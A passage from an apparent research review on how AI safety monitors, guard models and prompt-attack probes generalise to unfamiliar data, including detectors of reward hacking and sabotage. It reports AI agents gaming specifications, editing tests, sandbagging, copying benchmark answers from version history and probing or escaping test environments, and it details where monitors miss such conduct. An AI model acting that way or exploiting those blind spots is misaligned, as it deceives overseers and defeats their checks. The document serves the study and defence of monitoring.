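### The same misbehaviour in an unfamiliar format

A guard can also miss a kind of harm it normally detects when that harm appears in a different type of record. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by presenting each of 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in up to five formats: a prompt, a response, a longer conversation, a record of one agent's actions, and a record of several agents working together. They fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model on all the versions, training it both to predict the label and to form similar internal representations for different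 versions of the same case.

The table gives F1 scores for unsafe cases on three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or policies.

| Model | Main training material | ATBench (agent records) | PolicyGuardBench (supplied policies) | DynaBench (supplied policies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Prompts and responses | 10 | 4 | 57 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent records | 71 | 61 | 66 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Policy violations | 7 | 88 | 72 |
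| UniGuard-0.6B | Five formats | 66 | 65 | 75 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 67 | 82 | 77 |

An F1 of 10 means that the original Qwen3Guard caught only about one in twenty unsafe agent records, unless its precision was very low. PolicyGuard did very well on its own kind of task but failed on agent records, much as an abuse classifier does well on its own dataset and poorly on others. UniGuard did not fail in this way, and its scores on eight ordinary tests of prompts and responses fell by only 0.35 points on average. It was also less overconfident than the original Qwen3Guard. On ATBench, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 8 points, compared with 49 for Qwen3Guard.

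The new scores are still modest. If half the cases in a benchmark are unsafe, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67, so a score of 66 could come partly from flagging too much. UniGuard's training data also included synthetic agent records in other layouts, so the agent records in ATBench were not entirely new to it. Removing the synthetic agent records from training hurt performance more than removing prompts, responses or conversations. Pham and colleagues state that they tested transfer between formats and do not claim that UniGuard can handle new areas of harm.

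### Adding a category and foreseeing it

Supporters of giving a monitor a written policy argue that rules for AI systems change faster than anyone can retrain a classifier. An operator who discovers a new kind of misbehaviour can describe it in a paragraph and rerun the monitor on stored transcripts the same day, whereas Vidgen and colleagues needed four months to build their training set. This is an advantage after the first incident, but the operator still needs some labelled cases to check that the monitor follows the new rule. Without such cases, nobody would have noticed that Hy4 missed attacks on women even though the definition it was given listed sex.

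The objection to written definitions is that somebody must think of the category before the first incident. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* says of its own method that any written policy is incomplete, because nobody can know every harmful intent in advance. The guards that flagged almost nothing without a policy also support the objection.

A broad rule can cover cases that its author did not foresee, but it also produces false alarms. The broadest definition in Casanova and colleagues' experiment made models flag 130 too many posts in every 1,000. The question of whether an agent's latest action is malicious is also broad, and it worked on both attacks in the misuse benchmark. Its author had to realise that harm shows in what the agent does, whoever asked for it, but did not have to list prompt injection as a category.

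A test could measure how much foresight such a question needs. One team would write the monitor's instructions knowing only about decomposition attacks, and a second team would then test those instructions on injections. The first team could not adjust its wording to an attack it had not seen, so the result would be a fairer forecast of how the monitor would handle misbehaviour that nobody has described yet.

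## Prompt-attack detectors tested with one dataset left out

Researchers can run a similar test on trained detectors without a second team by leaving one dataset at a time out of training and testing on it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with probes for malicious prompts and found that the usual tests greatly overstate how well these probes work on unfamiliar data.

### Seventeen probes, each missing one dataset

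Fomin gathered about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Of these, 47% are malicious: requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's safety training), prompt injections, and attempts to extract a secret such as a password. The harmless prompts include company emails and everyday questions. Fomin ran every prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, recorded the model's activations at the end of the user's message, and trained a logistic regression classifier on them. Two datasets of password attacks had the same set-up, so Fomin merged them for testing, which left 17.

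In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the score for dataset *i* is

score*ᵢ* = Metric(*f*₋*ᵢ*, *Dᵢ*)

where *Dᵢ* is the dataset left out and *f*₋*ᵢ* is a classifier trained on all the others. With 17 datasets, this takes 17 classifiers. The usual alternative, five-fold cross-validation, shuffles all the prompts together, splits them into five parts, and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing.

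| Monitored model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The gap between performance in cross-validation and on unfamiliar datasets is 8 to 17 points. On Llama, the probe rated a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a malicious one in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in cross-validation and 88 of every 1,000 on unfamiliar datasets.

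Part of the drop could come from how Fomin calculated AUC. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so AUC can't be calculated for each of them separately, and Fomin pooled the scores of all 17 classifiers. If some classifiers tend to give higher scores than others, pooling lowers the AUC even when each classifier ranks its own prompts well. Accuracy on single datasets isn't affected by pooling, and it fell too. Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the Llama probe's accuracy with and without training prompts from the same source.

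| Dataset | Trained on the same source | Dataset left out | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (company emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
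| SafeGuard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The probe's performance on one unfamiliar dataset is a poor guide to its performance on the next. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out, although both consist of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool results, the Llama probe caught 99% and the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none. Small design choices also mattered. When Fomin read the Llama activations four tokens later, detection of injections in one email dataset fell from 71% to 29%.

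### How much the name of the dataset gives away

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts, five contain only harmless ones, and another, BIPIA, is 95% malicious. Based on the dataset sizes and class shares Fomin lists, a rule that gave every prompt the more common label in its dataset would be right about 90% of the time, without using the prompt's text. The Llama probe's accuracy on left-out datasets was 82%.

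Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each example came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, where random guessing would give about 6%. Emails, tool records and password games all have a recognisable format, which a probe can use much as classifiers used the word "football" in the Waseem and Hovy tweets. This shortcut raises scores in cross-validation, but it doesn't help on a dataset left out of training, because the classifier has had no chance to learn which class that dataset belongs to.

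To find the features responsible, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature ideally stands for one concept. Fomin trained a classifier on these features, retrained it with each dataset left out, and calculated how much of each feature's weight survived:

retention = the smallest value of *w*₋*ᵢ* / *w* over all datasets *i*

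Here *w* is the feature's weight when the classifier trains on every dataset, and *w*₋*ᵢ* is its weight without dataset *i*. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.9 without the company emails, 1.8 without one of the jailbreak datasets and 0.2 without the password attacks. Its retention is 0.2 / 2.0 = 0.1, so most of its weight comes from the password attacks. If its lowest weight had been 1.7, its retention would be 0.85. A negative retention means that leaving out a dataset turned a sign of malice into a sign of harmlessness, or the reverse.

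Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%) were shortcuts. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cutoff, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

A feature that truly recognises a kind of attack will also have low retention if one dataset supplies nearly all the examples of that attack, because the feature loses its weight when that dataset is left out. Mosscap supplies nearly all the password attacks, and 6 of the 14 shortcuts on Llama depended on it. We can't tell from retention alone whether those six features respond to the attack or to the format.

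The 14 features do not explain the gap either. When Fomin removed them, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop.

When a dataset contains both malicious and harmless prompts, recognising that a prompt came from it doesn't reveal the prompt's label. On the five such datasets other than BIPIA, the average loss was still 12.5 points, with a range of 3 to 22, so the one-class datasets can't explain all of the loss. Some of it may come from unfamiliar wording, and some from dataset builders drawing the line between malicious and harmless in different places.

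### Remedies that changed the method, and one that changed the data

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, none of which needs prompts from the left-out dataset.

| Remedy | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Removing the shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Adversarial training, which penalises activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
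| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Giving all datasets equal weight | −1.0 |
| Subspace projection | −1.75 |

Subspace projection did worst, and the reason is informative. Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, *u*₁ to *u*₁₆, and subtracted them from each prompt's activations *h*:

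*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*₁)*u*₁ − … − (*h*·*u*₁₆)*u*₁₆

Subtracting 16 random directions made almost no difference to accuracy (−0.02 points). Subtracting the directions that identify a dataset raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of email injections and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. These directions evidently also help to identify attacks, so subtracting them removes some of the information a probe uses to detect attacks.

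Fomin tested only a limited range of settings, but the result fits earlier findings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight special training methods with ordinary training on image recognition and found that none did better on unfamiliar sources. General adaptation methods also failed to help abuse classifiers, although contrasting examples did help.

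Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tried contrasting examples on probes for AI agents. These probes are usually trained to distinguish moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. A classifier given only seven numbers, such as text length and position in the conversation, made that distinction with an AUC of at least 0.91 without any access to the model.

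The researchers added two kinds of harmless example. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" is a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table gives the median share flagged across six models, with the same type of classifier throughout. Applications are "new" if they contributed no training data, as a travel service would be for a probe trained on banking.

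| Share flagged | Familiar, usual data | Familiar, with added examples | New, usual data | New, with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Attacks in plain text | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

False alarms fell steeply in familiar applications, with little change in detection. They also fell in new applications, but there the probe missed many more plain-text attacks. The AUC for distinguishing formatted attacks from their clean counterparts rose from 0.92 to 0.98 in familiar applications but only from 0.91 to 0.92 in new ones, so much of the reduction in false alarms in new applications probably came from the probe giving lower scores overall.

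Adding examples of one attack can even weaken detection of others. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama-3, it caught 0.2% of one family of attacks, which add a specially built string to the prompt. After the researchers replaced 200 reference prompts with examples resembling that family, the detector caught all of that family's attacks, but its average detection of eleven other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family from 44% to 32% and of the others from 47% to about 10%.

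### Leaving out a whole category of attack

A left-out dataset may not contain a new kind of attack, since the remaining datasets may include similar attacks. Fomin therefore also left out whole categories. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy, which for datasets containing only attacks is the share it caught.

| Category tested | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
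| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Overall, AUC was 2.8 points lower than with one dataset left out, where it was already 8.4 points lower than in cross-validation. This may mean that an unfamiliar source does more harm than an unfamiliar kind of attack, but the small loss on jailbreaks is weak evidence for that, because several of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks and apparently stayed in training.

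Harmful requests are a better test of novelty. AdvBench and HarmBench produce very similar activations in the model, so with only one of them left out, the probe had still trained on something similar. Leaving out both raised its miss rate from 29% to 55%. Leaving out Mosscap also comes close to withholding a whole kind of attack, and the probe then missed 21% of the password attacks. Related examples don't always help, though. For injections, leaving out the other injection datasets raised accuracy on one of the three by 10 points.

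### Guard models and a prompted judge at equal false alarm rates

Fomin compared the Llama probe with two guard models from Meta, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, and with Llama-3.1-8B as a prompted judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that the probe and the other model had the same false alarm rate on the wholly harmless datasets. The probe had not been trained on the dataset being tested. The guard models can't process the tool records in InjecAgent.

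| Detector | False alarm rate | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injections in emails, tables and code | Injections in tool results | Password attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37% | 49% | 37% | n/a | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 46% | 20% | 21% | 24% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97% | 29% | 27% | n/a | 15% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 64% | 56% | 60% | 88% | 54% |
| Prompted judge | 4.4% | 86% | 60% | 7% | 22% | 32% |
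| Probe | 4.4% | 67% | 63% | 65% | 95% | 63% |

Fomin writes in the summary that the probe leads all three rivals on injections, but Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many as the probe at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The probe leads only at rates of 3% or more, which would flag too many harmless prompts in live traffic. Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on password attacks may come from a shortcut, because every prompt in that dataset contains the same instruction to protect a password.

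The judge's low score on injections depended partly on its prompt. Fomin tried four prompts on a smaller sample, and the judge caught between 11% and 93% of injections depending on which it was given. With the prompt that caught 93%, it also flagged 19% of harmless inputs. With the best usable prompt, which included three worked examples, it caught 46% with a false alarm rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68% at about the same rate. A larger model might do better than Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

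The false alarm rates are also averages over different kinds of harmless text. At its default threshold, the probe flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, but 17% of the company emails. Tehabsim and colleagues trained probes on four models and set each threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts. The same thresholds flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

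When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, the probes' average detection rate across twelve unfamiliar attack families fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. With false alarms limited to 1%, it was 19–42%. Some complete failures did not show up in AUC. On one model, the probe had an AUC of 0.885 on attacks that add a string to the prompt, but it caught none of them with false alarms limited to 5%.

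Ready-made detectors vary just as much across datasets. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 of them on three prompt-injection benchmarks, with a false alarm rate of 1% on each. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in BIPIA but 2% of those in AgentDojo, which simulates agents at work. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though not on the attacks Liu used for testing.

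Liu also tested whether training on an attack's text is enough for a detector to catch it. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third test, but as short prompts, and Liu placed them inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool results containing instructions it had trained on and 56% of those containing the others. Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both agent benchmarks, had no known overlap with them but had trained on similar kinds of input. These results support collecting harmless and malicious examples in the format that a monitor will read, even if nobody can predict the text of the next attack.

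### Predicting a guard's mistakes

An operator who can't prevent mistakes on unfamiliar data might still predict which verdicts are wrong. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tested this for services whose privacy rules stop staff from reading users' prompts. A second model, the checker, receives a prompt *x* and the guard's verdict *ŷ*, and estimates the probability that the verdict matches the true label *y*:

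*c* = P(*y* = *ŷ* | *x*, *ŷ*)

The researchers used 13 datasets, many of which Fomin also used, and left out each in turn. The three guards missed 46% to 59% of malicious prompts on average. The types of checker included GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model given instructions and ten labelled examples from the other datasets, and Phi-4, a smaller open model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Best GPT-5.4 checker's accuracy | Phi-4 checker's accuracy |
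|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68% | 79% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 69% | 83% | 76% |

A checker that always trusted the guard would be as accurate as the guard, so the difference between the columns is the checker's gain in accuracy. This gain was largest for the weakest guard. The best GPT-5.4 checker for Qwen3Guard improved on the guard in only 6 of the 13 datasets, which the averages don't show.

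The gain may come simply from GPT-5.4 being better than these guards at recognising attacks. With only two labels, calling a "safe" verdict wrong is the same as calling the prompt unsafe. GPT-5.4's accuracy was also fairly similar for all three guards, as expected if it mostly judged the prompts itself. Faulkner and colleagues did not have GPT-5.4 label the prompts directly, so we can't tell from their results whether seeing the guard's verdict helped.

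The checkers' probabilities were unreliable on unfamiliar datasets. Phi-4's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 21 to 23 points on average, so an operator could not use it to estimate a guard's error rate. The confidence was better for ranking verdicts, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.78 for telling correct ones from wrong ones.

Faulkner and colleagues therefore suggest accepting the verdicts with the highest scores and sending the rest to a stronger model. If an operator accepted every verdict, 33% to 44% would be wrong, depending on the guard. With the best checker for each guard, the operator could keep 38% to 52% of verdicts at an error rate of 15%. But the researchers used the test data's labels to choose the score cutoffs. An operator facing a new kind of attack would have no such labels and would have to guess which cutoff keeps errors at 15%.

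## Monitors of AI agents tested on other kinds of misbehaviour

The detectors that Fomin tested look for attacks in the text a model receives. A monitor of an AI agent also has to judge what the agent does, and testing it requires reliable examples of good and bad conduct. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,010 such examples in three categories. Of these, 1,172 concern safety and permissions, where the bad answers include insecure code and help with harmful requests. Another 962 concern sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer. The remaining 876 concern specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work.

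### A good and a bad answer to every task

Each bad answer in the benchmark is paired with a harmless one written for the same task, so a monitor can't beat guessing just by recognising suspicious, hard or unusual tasks. If it flags every answer to 60% of the tasks, for example, it catches 60% of the bad answers but also flags 60% of the harmless ones. Its miss rate and false alarm rate then add up to 100%, which is no better than guessing. Many of the datasets Fomin used lack this protection because they contain only malicious or only harmless prompts.

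To get examples of sycophancy, Yang and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a cue, such as a user's claim to be certain that the answer is D. They excluded ordinary mistakes by keeping an example only if the same model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. To get examples of specification gaming, they added hints about weaknesses in the evaluation, such as the fact that the system does not check a model's report of whether its tests passed. The hints did not tell the model to cheat, and two reviewers had to agree that it had cheated.

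Pairing does not remove every shortcut. All the sycophantic answers are wrong and all their partners are right, so a monitor that can solve the problem can tell them apart without detecting the cue. The labels for the safety questions have a different weakness, because they come from a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers, and the better answer to a harmful request may still be harmful.

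### Twenty-two models as monitors

Yang and colleagues gave the examples and written instructions to 22 language models, mostly inexpensive ones. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54, though with only 22 models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.78. Some models, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, had fairly low rates of both errors.

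Changing the prompt mostly lowered either the miss rate or the false alarm rate while raising the other. The table gives both rates, with the miss rate first, for four models under three prompts.

| Monitor | Verdict only | Verdict with quoted evidence | Prompt with labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
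| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Average accuracy over the two classes was between 62% and 75% in all twelve cases. Only Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds when it had to quote evidence.

No category was hard for every model. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o-mini missed 49% of safety violations and 18% of specification gaming, while DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% and 10%. But all four models flagged about half or more of the harmless answers to the gaming tasks. The hints may be the cause, since they are in the prompt for both the harmless and the gaming answers, and a monitor might flag an answer because of a hint that the monitored model ignored. The malicious notes in the misuse benchmark caused this kind of error when monitors judged the whole conversation.

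### Training on one kind and testing on another

The same team then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, as a monitor. The training data contained 153,581 examples, which did not have to be paired. The researchers trained one version on all the data and others on a single kind of misbehaviour.

Training the monitor on safety violations in code cut its miss rate for them from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but it still missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophantic answers to questions gave low miss rates on almost every kind of misbehaviour because the monitor flagged most things, with false alarm rates of 64% to 93%. The version trained on everything missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before training.

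The training data described as "everything" apparently included no specification gaming. Yang and colleagues call that category unseen, and the five subsets they trained on separately cover only the other two categories. The 70% figure therefore measures performance on a kind of misbehaviour left out of training, much like the tests on unfamiliar target groups in abuse detection.

The researchers conclude that training helps mainly with the kind of misbehaviour it covers. They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-8B, and its results look less discouraging when we consider both misses and false alarms. The table gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate, for specification gaming only.

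| Training data | Gaming in code | Average accuracy | Gaming in answers to questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% / 47% | 55% | 37% / 13% | 75% |
| Safety violations in code | 90% / 1% | 55% | 56% / 0.2% | 72% |
| Safety violations in answers | 44% / 19% | 68% | 35% / 2% | 82% |
| Sycophancy in answers | 15% / 79% | 53% | 12% / 21% | 83% |
| Everything | 78% / 0.7% | 61% | 42% / 0.9% | 79% |

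Before training, the model flagged 57% of the gamed code and 47% of the honest code, so it could barely tell them apart. After training on everything, it flagged 22% of the gamed code and 0.7% of the honest code. If one piece of code in 100 were gamed, about 1% of the untrained model's flags would be correct, compared with about 24% of the trained monitor's. The trained monitor missed more gamed code because it flagged far less code overall, although it was slightly better at telling the two apart.

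Training on safety violations in answers lowered both error rates on gaming in answers, so some of what the monitor learned carried over to a new kind of misbehaviour. Training on safety violations in code brought no such benefit. A monitor that misses 78% of gaming in code is a poor safeguard, and the best average accuracy on gaming in code was only 68%.

Because these monitors give a yes-or-no verdict, the results don't show how many more cases a lower threshold would have caught. They also come from two small models, and larger ones may generalise better.

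### Reward hacking from an unfamiliar source

AUC avoids the threshold problem, and Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, used it to test detectors of reward hacking. This term overlaps with specification gaming and means getting a good score without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on transcripts from six sources, leaving out one at a time for testing. The monitor's score came from the probabilities it gave to two possible next words:

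score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

| Source left out | Transcripts | AUC before training | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown-Code | 334 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Jozdien | 1,605 | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| Matonski | 100 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| MALT | 419 | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| TRACE | 517 | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average of the six | | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Training helped the detector on five sources but made it much worse on the sixth, School of Reward Hacks. This may be because nearly every task in School of Reward Hacks has both a hacked and an honest answer. Of the five sources left for training, only Matonski, the smallest, has such pairs. A detector could do well on the other four by learning which tasks or formats go with hacking, but this would not help it distinguish two answers to the same task. Quan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

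They tried another training method on the same source. The model reasoned in writing, then stated a probability *p* that the transcript showed hacking, and earned a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for hacking and 0 otherwise. AUC on School of Reward Hacks rose by 0.018, too little to distinguish from chance. The method avoided the large drop, but about a third of the model's outputs contained no usable probability.

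The first method also made some errors much more confident. Log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.55 to 1.37 on average over the six sources, so the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct label fell from about 58% to 25%. An operator who used those probabilities to choose a threshold would be worse off than before training, even though the average ranking improved.

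Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a somewhat stronger model given only written instructions, did better than the trained one, with an average AUC of 0.951 on the same six sources. However, the four strongest models that Quan and colleagues tested on all six were 11 to 16 points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four. MALT and TRACE contain long records of agents using tools, which agent monitors have to read, but they also differ from the other sources in several other ways.

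Training on one format also failed to carry over to another. A detector trained on free-form transcripts had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out transcripts from the same sources, but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions about similar misbehaviour, below the untrained model's 0.587. A detector trained on the multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.999 on that format and 0.492 on transcripts.

Detectors seem to transfer better between similar kinds of misbehaviour, as they did between hatred based on race and on religion. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a detector trained on sycophancy could recognise answers padded to look better, and one trained on padding could recognise sycophancy, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Between either of these and the gaming of coding tasks, AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. The misbehaviour itself transferred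 more easily than the detectors did. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36% to 59%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy. A developer who discovers one kind of misbehaviour may therefore also have a second kind that the detector for the first would barely detect.

How developers label training examples can matter as much as which kinds of examples they include. *hacktrace* (2026) studies coding problems in which a model can edit the tests that check its work. Detectors trained to recognise successful exploits had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.99 on successful exploits, but only 0.13 to 0.65 on all attempts at a shortcut, whether or not they succeeded. The worst detectors usually ranked attempts as less suspicious than honest code, which could happen if failed attempts were labelled harmless in training. Detectors trained to recognise attempts had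 an AUC of 0.96 to 0.998 on them. Bourgeade and colleagues' classifiers had a similar problem when a dataset about one kind of hate labelled every other kind as normal.

### Elicited and natural misbehaviour

In most of these examples, researchers instructed or tempted a model to misbehave. Natural cases, in which nobody prompted the misbehaviour, are scarce. METR (2025) searched for them in its own evaluations when it built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 transcripts and confirmed misbehaviour in 1,676. Of these, 1,505 came from prompts designed to produce it and 171 were natural. METR found no natural examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

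In the elicited cases, the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task. METR had another model delete these remarks to make the cases look natural, but warns that many are still more obvious than a capable agent's own sabotage might be.

METR's best prompted monitors had an AUC of 0.96 on reward hacking, where the examples are natural, and 0.91 on sandbagging, where they are elicited. At a 5% false alarm rate, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. The two sets contain different behaviour, so the higher score on natural cases doesn't mean that natural misbehaviour is easier to detect. Access to the agent's reasoning made a large difference for sandbagging but little for reward hacking, which usually leaves traces in the code.

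The natural cases are also a biased sample. METR found them by looking for unusual scores, searching for words like "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and running an automatic classifier. Subtle cases that contain none of those words and produce an ordinary score would be missing from the test, just as hate without slurs is missing from datasets collected by searching for slurs. A monitor's miss rate on MALT could therefore be lower than its miss rate on all natural reward hacking.

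The Countdown-Code result in *RH-Detect* comes close to the test needed, in which a monitor is trained on elicited misbehaviour and tested on natural misbehaviour. In Countdown-Code, a model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and could also edit the program that checked the answer, but nobody told it to cheat. The misbehaviour in the five training sources is almost all elicited. Even in MALT, Quan and colleagues' category counts imply that at most 12 of the 419 transcripts they used show natural misbehaviour, because the other 407 are elicited sabotage or harmless runs.

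The detector trained on these sources had an AUC of 0.999 on Countdown-Code, so a detector trained on elicited misbehaviour can catch natural cases. But this test was easy. The hack deletes one essential check from a short program, and the untrained model already scored 0.969. Detection of explicit insults likewise transferred well from Wikipedia to Twitter, while detection of subtler abuse did not.

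Real incidents differ from both kinds of dataset. In the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found no case in which Claude tried to hide evidence of what it had done. When METR elicited sabotage, by contrast, it instructed models to avoid getting caught. A monitor's success in detecting the natural cases found so far may therefore be weak evidence that it can detect misbehaviour a model tries to hide.

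Researchers can also create test cases by changing one detail of a real incident. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Researchers could give a monitor both versions to check whether its verdict depends on the agent's apparent belief that the target was fake.

Since the incidents, developers have had real examples to use in building monitors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to probe or escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier covers a known kind of misbehaviour, so its performance on repeat incidents would not show how it handles new kinds.

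### Finding misbehaviour before anyone has named it

All the monitors discussed so far depend on someone having described or collected the misbehaviour in advance. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) is designed to remove that requirement. The tool compares groups of agent transcripts, such as several models on one benchmark, and shows a person which actions are unusually common in one group. The person then decides whether those actions are wrong.

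Hodoscope first splits each transcript into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action and its apparent purpose in two short lines, leaving out file names and other details of the project. Without this step, actions might cluster by project instead of by what the agent was doing. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and the tool places these on a two-dimensional map where similar actions are close together. For each point *p* on the map, it then calculates

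Δ(*p*) = density in this group − average density in the other groups

If a group has a density of 0.6 at some point and two other groups have 0.1 and 0.2, Δ is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. The map shows areas with a high Δ in red. The tool can also produce a reading list, which favours actions with a high Δ that are far from those already listed, so that a reviewer doesn't keep reading similar actions.

The main discovery was a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the benchmark's builders removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's version history, and one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had an unusual cluster of commands for reading that history. Inspection showed that it was copying the answers. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, while four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are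 multiples of one-sixteenth, so the benchmark probably has only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of its eight solved tasks and the others lost two each. Variation between runs might partly explain that difference.

The researchers also rediscovered two known problems. The model iQuest-Coder had made similar use of version history on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and GPT-5 had cheated on ImpossibleBench, where the tasks have no honest solution. To measure the effort saved, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case.

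| Benchmark | Share of the group's actions that were misbehaviour | Random order | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without comparing groups | Hodoscope without summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 4 | 62 | 8 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29 | 3 | 4 | 31 |

The tool reduced the amount a reviewer had to read by a factor of 6 to 23. Its central idea is to compare groups, which made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, sampling from the densest areas of one group's map worked about as well. These figures cover only the group known to contain the misbehaviour. On Commit0, a reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models to suspect would have to read the top of all 15 lists, though that is still little work. Summarising and mapping nearly 12,000 actions cost about $35.

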